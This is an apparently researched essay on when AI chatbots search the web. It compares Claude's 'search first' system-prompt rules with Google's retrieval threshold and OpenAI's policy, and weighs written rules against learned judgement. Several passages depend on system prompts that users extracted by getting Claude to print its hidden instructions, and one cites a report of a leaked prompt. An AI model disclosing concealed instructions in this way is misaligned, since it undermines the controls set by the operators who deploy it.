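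A developer who uses a fixed collection knows its date in advance and can factor it into the decision to search. On the live web, the system usually can't get a page's date until after it searches, so it must then decide whether to use the page. One way is to compare the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. On ClashEval, a rule that did this using GPT-4o's answer probabilities, adjusted for their different ranges, raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. But a model can still assign a high probability to a remembered fact that has changed, so the same rule could reject a correct new document in favour of an outdated memory.

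In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) have the model state its answer from memory and the document's answer separately, then resolve any conflict. On questions where they had swapped one name for another, this scored 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for only warning the model about conflicts. A system using this method could also compare the document's date with the training cutoff. It should usually prefer a document from after the cutoff, because the answer may have changed since training. If an older document conflicts with memory, the model may have learned about a change made after the document was written, so the system should look for a newer source before dropping the remembered answer.

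## Written search rules in deployed chatbots

A company can also tell its chatbot in plain English when to search. The instructions go in the system prompt, which the company's software puts at the start of every conversation and users don't normally see. Claude is the best-documented case. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, Breunig (2025) put Claude 4's system prompt at about 23,000 tokens, more than 11% of what the model could read at once. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions, though many of the instructions concern copyright rather than when to search.

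### From offering a search to requiring one

In early 2025, Anthropic told Claude 3.7 to answer most questions from memory, and to offer a search if one might help but the need wasn't obvious. It told Claude 4, released that May, to answer from memory if the information was stable and to search immediately if the topic was time-sensitive. If the need for a search was unclear, Claude was still to answer and offer one, although Breunig presents the change as the end of asking for permission.

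Answering from memory and offering to search does no harm when the remembered answer is right, but it leaves the user to decide whether to search. The user asked because they didn't know the answer, so they can hardly judge whether it is out of date. If they accept the offer, they also wait through an extra exchange.

Users' captures of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, show the opposite default. In one of them, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), a block near the top named "search_first" requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as what a product costs or who leads a country. It states that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." It also forbids answering from memory and then offering to check, which was the policy for doubtful cases a year earlier.

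The block does not apply to everything. Further down, the same prompt lists examples of both kinds of question:

| Answer from memory | Search first |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Who is the chief executive of Netflix? |
| When was the Constitution signed? | Which policies are in effect? |
| Where did Marie Curie study? | Is Joe Rogan's podcast still airing? |
| Explain special relativity | Anything with a short or version-like name, such as "o3" |

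Claude should search when in doubt, and also when a question looks settled but is in the present tense, such as whether a certain country is democratic. Other rules are meant to avoid outdated pages. For example, Claude should put the actual current year in its queries, because searching for "latest iPhone 2025" in 2026 would return old results.

Ignoring confidence makes sense for facts that change, since a model can assign high confidence to an outdated answer. The written rule instead sorts questions by whether their answers tend to change, much as FreshQA does.

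The rule also doesn't need adjusting as the model ages, although it may be slightly too strict at first. Opus 4.7 came out two and a half months after its reliable cutoff. With the invented figures for the officeholder, on release it would have been right 93% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. By early June searching would have become the better choice, and the unchanged prompt would still have required it.

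### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that no other major AI company does this. The published text leaves out Claude's tool descriptions. The Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* also has no search-first block. This prompt seems to be written for chats with search switched off, since it has Claude give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and suggest turning search on.

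The rules for chats with search on therefore come from users who got Claude to write out its own prompt. These copies can contain mistakes, and a model could also invent or paraphrase instructions. The one quoted above is labelled 22 April, but its text gives the current date as 4 May. The search-first block is probably genuine, because other copies have the same wording. A model inventing its instructions would be unlikely to give several people identical sentences, though users could have copied from each other. One user's comparison of prompts, *Claude Opus 4.7*, places the block in the same position, marks it as new on 17 April and shows that the Sonnet 4.6 prompt lacked it.

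It is less certain that the block applied to everyone. The published and captured prompts for Opus 4.7 also differ in sections unrelated to search, so Anthropic may have been running more than one version.

In September 2026, Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to its reply, its web search guidelines and some other instructions were in separate blocks that the software adds depending on the features in use. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits the captures. *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a capture of the Fable 5.1 prompt had about 275,000 characters, while the published text had about 27,000. The search rules were in the unpublished part.

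The gap looks even larger for Fable 5.2, at 953,659 characters to 31,881, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). That comparison is less useful because the captured prompt came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and about a third of it describes 128 tools.

### Whether later models kept the rule

Opus 4.8 seems to have kept the search-first block, and Fable 5 seems to have dropped it. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* compares the two prompts and appears to show the block on only one side. That side must be Opus 4.8's, because the block is missing from the start of *Mythos system prompt*, the Fable 5 prompt that gsans (2026) captured in June 2026, and from two other copies, *System prompt* and *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026).

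The Fable 5 prompt keeps most of the policy. Its section on the knowledge cutoff still requires Claude to search, without asking permission, for anything that could have changed, and to search before answering about deaths, elections and current officeholders. That section no longer includes the sentence about confidence or the repeated instructions to search every time.

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, lists "Search before answering" among the instructions that were added and then removed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. He argues that Anthropic often corrects a bad habit in the prompt, then trains the next model not to have it so that the instruction can be deleted. Anthropic had earlier dropped Claude 3.7's instruction to count letters one by one from Claude 4's prompt, and Claude 4 still gave Willison the right number of Rs in "strawberry". Training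 could plausibly explain the removal of the search instruction too, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this from the prompts alone.

Anthropic also changed its instructions on how much to search. Up to Fable 5, the prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig guesses that newer models took the numbers too literally. He cites a reviewer, Mike Taylor, who got terrible slides from Fable with an old set of instructions and much better slides after deleting much of the old instructions.

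### Writing single facts into the prompt

Anthropic's current instructions for Claude when it has no search tool are in its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the English prompt of 9 November. Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of May 2026. When a user asks about current news or officeholders, Claude gives what it last knew, "notes it may be outdated, and points to web search". It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't verify. FreshQA's Strict grading would fail many of these answers, but they are much better for users than ChatGPT's flat denial of Maduro's capture.

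Anthropic can also put a missing fact into the prompt. Claude 4's prompt stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The inauguration fell just before the model's reliable cutoff at the end of that month, but the training data covered it poorly. Willison explains that without the note Claude would deny that Trump was president, because it had learned so much about his false claim to have won in 2020.

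The note was still in the prompt for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It is absent from the published prompts for Sonnet 4.6 (reliable cutoff August 2025) and Opus 4.7 (cutoff January 2026). Both models' training data would have contained many months of text about Trump's second term.

A longer notice in the Opus 5 prompt covers events that happened after the cutoff. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with American export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Users are likely to ask Claude about this, and without the notice it might dismiss the story as implausible. The notice contains the dates and instructions not to deny the suspension and to check for newer information if Claude can search.

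The prompt also corrects at least one dangerous stale answer. For eating disorders, Claude should recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which has permanently closed. A model trained on years of web pages would probably have learned the old recommendation well, and a user in distress may not think to check it.

These notes are quick to write and work without a search, but they suit only a small number of important facts. Each note takes up space in every conversation. Willison points out that models tend to mention whatever is in their prompts, which is why the note about Trump came with an instruction not to bring it up unless it was relevant. The notes can also go out of date. Anthropic's prompt of 30 October listed Fable 5.1 among its most recent models, and ten days later the company had to change that to Fable 5.2.

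### Google's threshold and OpenAI's policy

Google once let developers control when a model searched by setting a number instead of a rule. In October 2024, it added "dynamic retrieval" to the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models. The system scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much a search was likely to help, and searched if the score reached a threshold. The default threshold was 0.3, and a threshold of 0 meant searching every time. In the documentation's examples, a request for a poem about peonies scored low and a question about the latest Formula 1 race scored close to 1.

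The threshold let each developer balance missed searches against needless ones. A news app could set a low threshold and a story-writing app a high one. The software applied the threshold, so the model couldn't override it. But Google didn't explain how it calculated the scores, so developers had to find a good threshold by trial and error. Dynamic retrieval worked with Gemini 1.5. For Gemini 2.0 and later, Google replaced it with a search tool, and the model decides when to use it.

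OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT is much less specific. According to its help pages, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web, and users can also request a search. OpenAI has not published a list of the kinds of question that require a search, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT is breaking a rule when it skips one.

### Fixed rules or learned judgement

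The biggest advantage of a written rule is that a company can correct it quickly. Anthropic can change a sentence in the prompt and have it apply to new conversations, whereas changing a learned habit takes more training. People can also read a rule and spot errors that nobody could find by inspecting a model's weights. Claude 4's list of questions that never need a search included "what's the latest news", which contradicts the instruction to search immediately on time-sensitive topics. Similarly, in the Opus 4.7 capture, an example in a part about files treats a question about the top video game companies by net worth as one to answer from memory, although net worth changes constantly.

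Claude searches more often under a fixed rule, because it has to look up an officeholder who has just been elected as well as one who left last month. Each search makes the user wait. A model could safely skip some of these searches only if it could tell which answers had changed. For questions about current officeholders and prices, the extra searches seem worth it.

Even a strict rule relies on the model's judgement, since Claude has to recognise that a question is about the present. That is easy when the user asks who runs Netflix, but much harder with a question like the one about lead in workers' blood. The Opus 4.7 prompt includes an instruction not to search for well-established technical facts, and many of the medical claims in Ahmed and colleagues' collection of reversals would have looked like such facts before they were overturned.

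Anthropic has since written a stricter rule for one medical subject. In the Opus 5 prompt, if a user says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. The rule is based on the harm a small error could do rather than on how often labels change. In this case, V in the earlier formula for when to search is so large that C hardly matters.

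Rules that tell a model to act before asking the user could make over-searching worse. The published Opus 4.7 prompt tells Claude to try to resolve an ambiguous request with its tools before asking the user. For the question about the capital of Georgia, looking up the user's location might help, but a web search would not.

Written rules could sensibly list the kinds of fact that change and leave the model to decide when to look up obscure facts and how many searches to make. The Fable prompts have moved roughly in this direction, with firm rules for officeholders and elections and a general instruction about the number of searches.

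### Whether the rules change behaviour

No public test seems to have compared the same Claude model with and without the search-first block. Willison's experience with another rule suggests that the prompt can have a strong effect. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words as the example. But this was a single attempt, using a request copied from the prompt. General rules are easier to ignore, as Zhang and colleagues found when they put their stopping rule in the prompt.

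Kale's results also suggest that a search-first rule would have a limited effect. Kale paid for each search, so the tests almost certainly ran through the API, where Anthropic's published system prompts don't apply. Even without the search rules in those prompts, Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped the search on questions about changed facts. If it had searched every time, with the same rate of success, its accuracy would have risen from 66% to only about 71%.

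The effect could be larger on questions that don't contain words like "currently". Anyone with access to the API could measure it by giving one model the same questions with and without the captured block, then counting the searches and the right answers.
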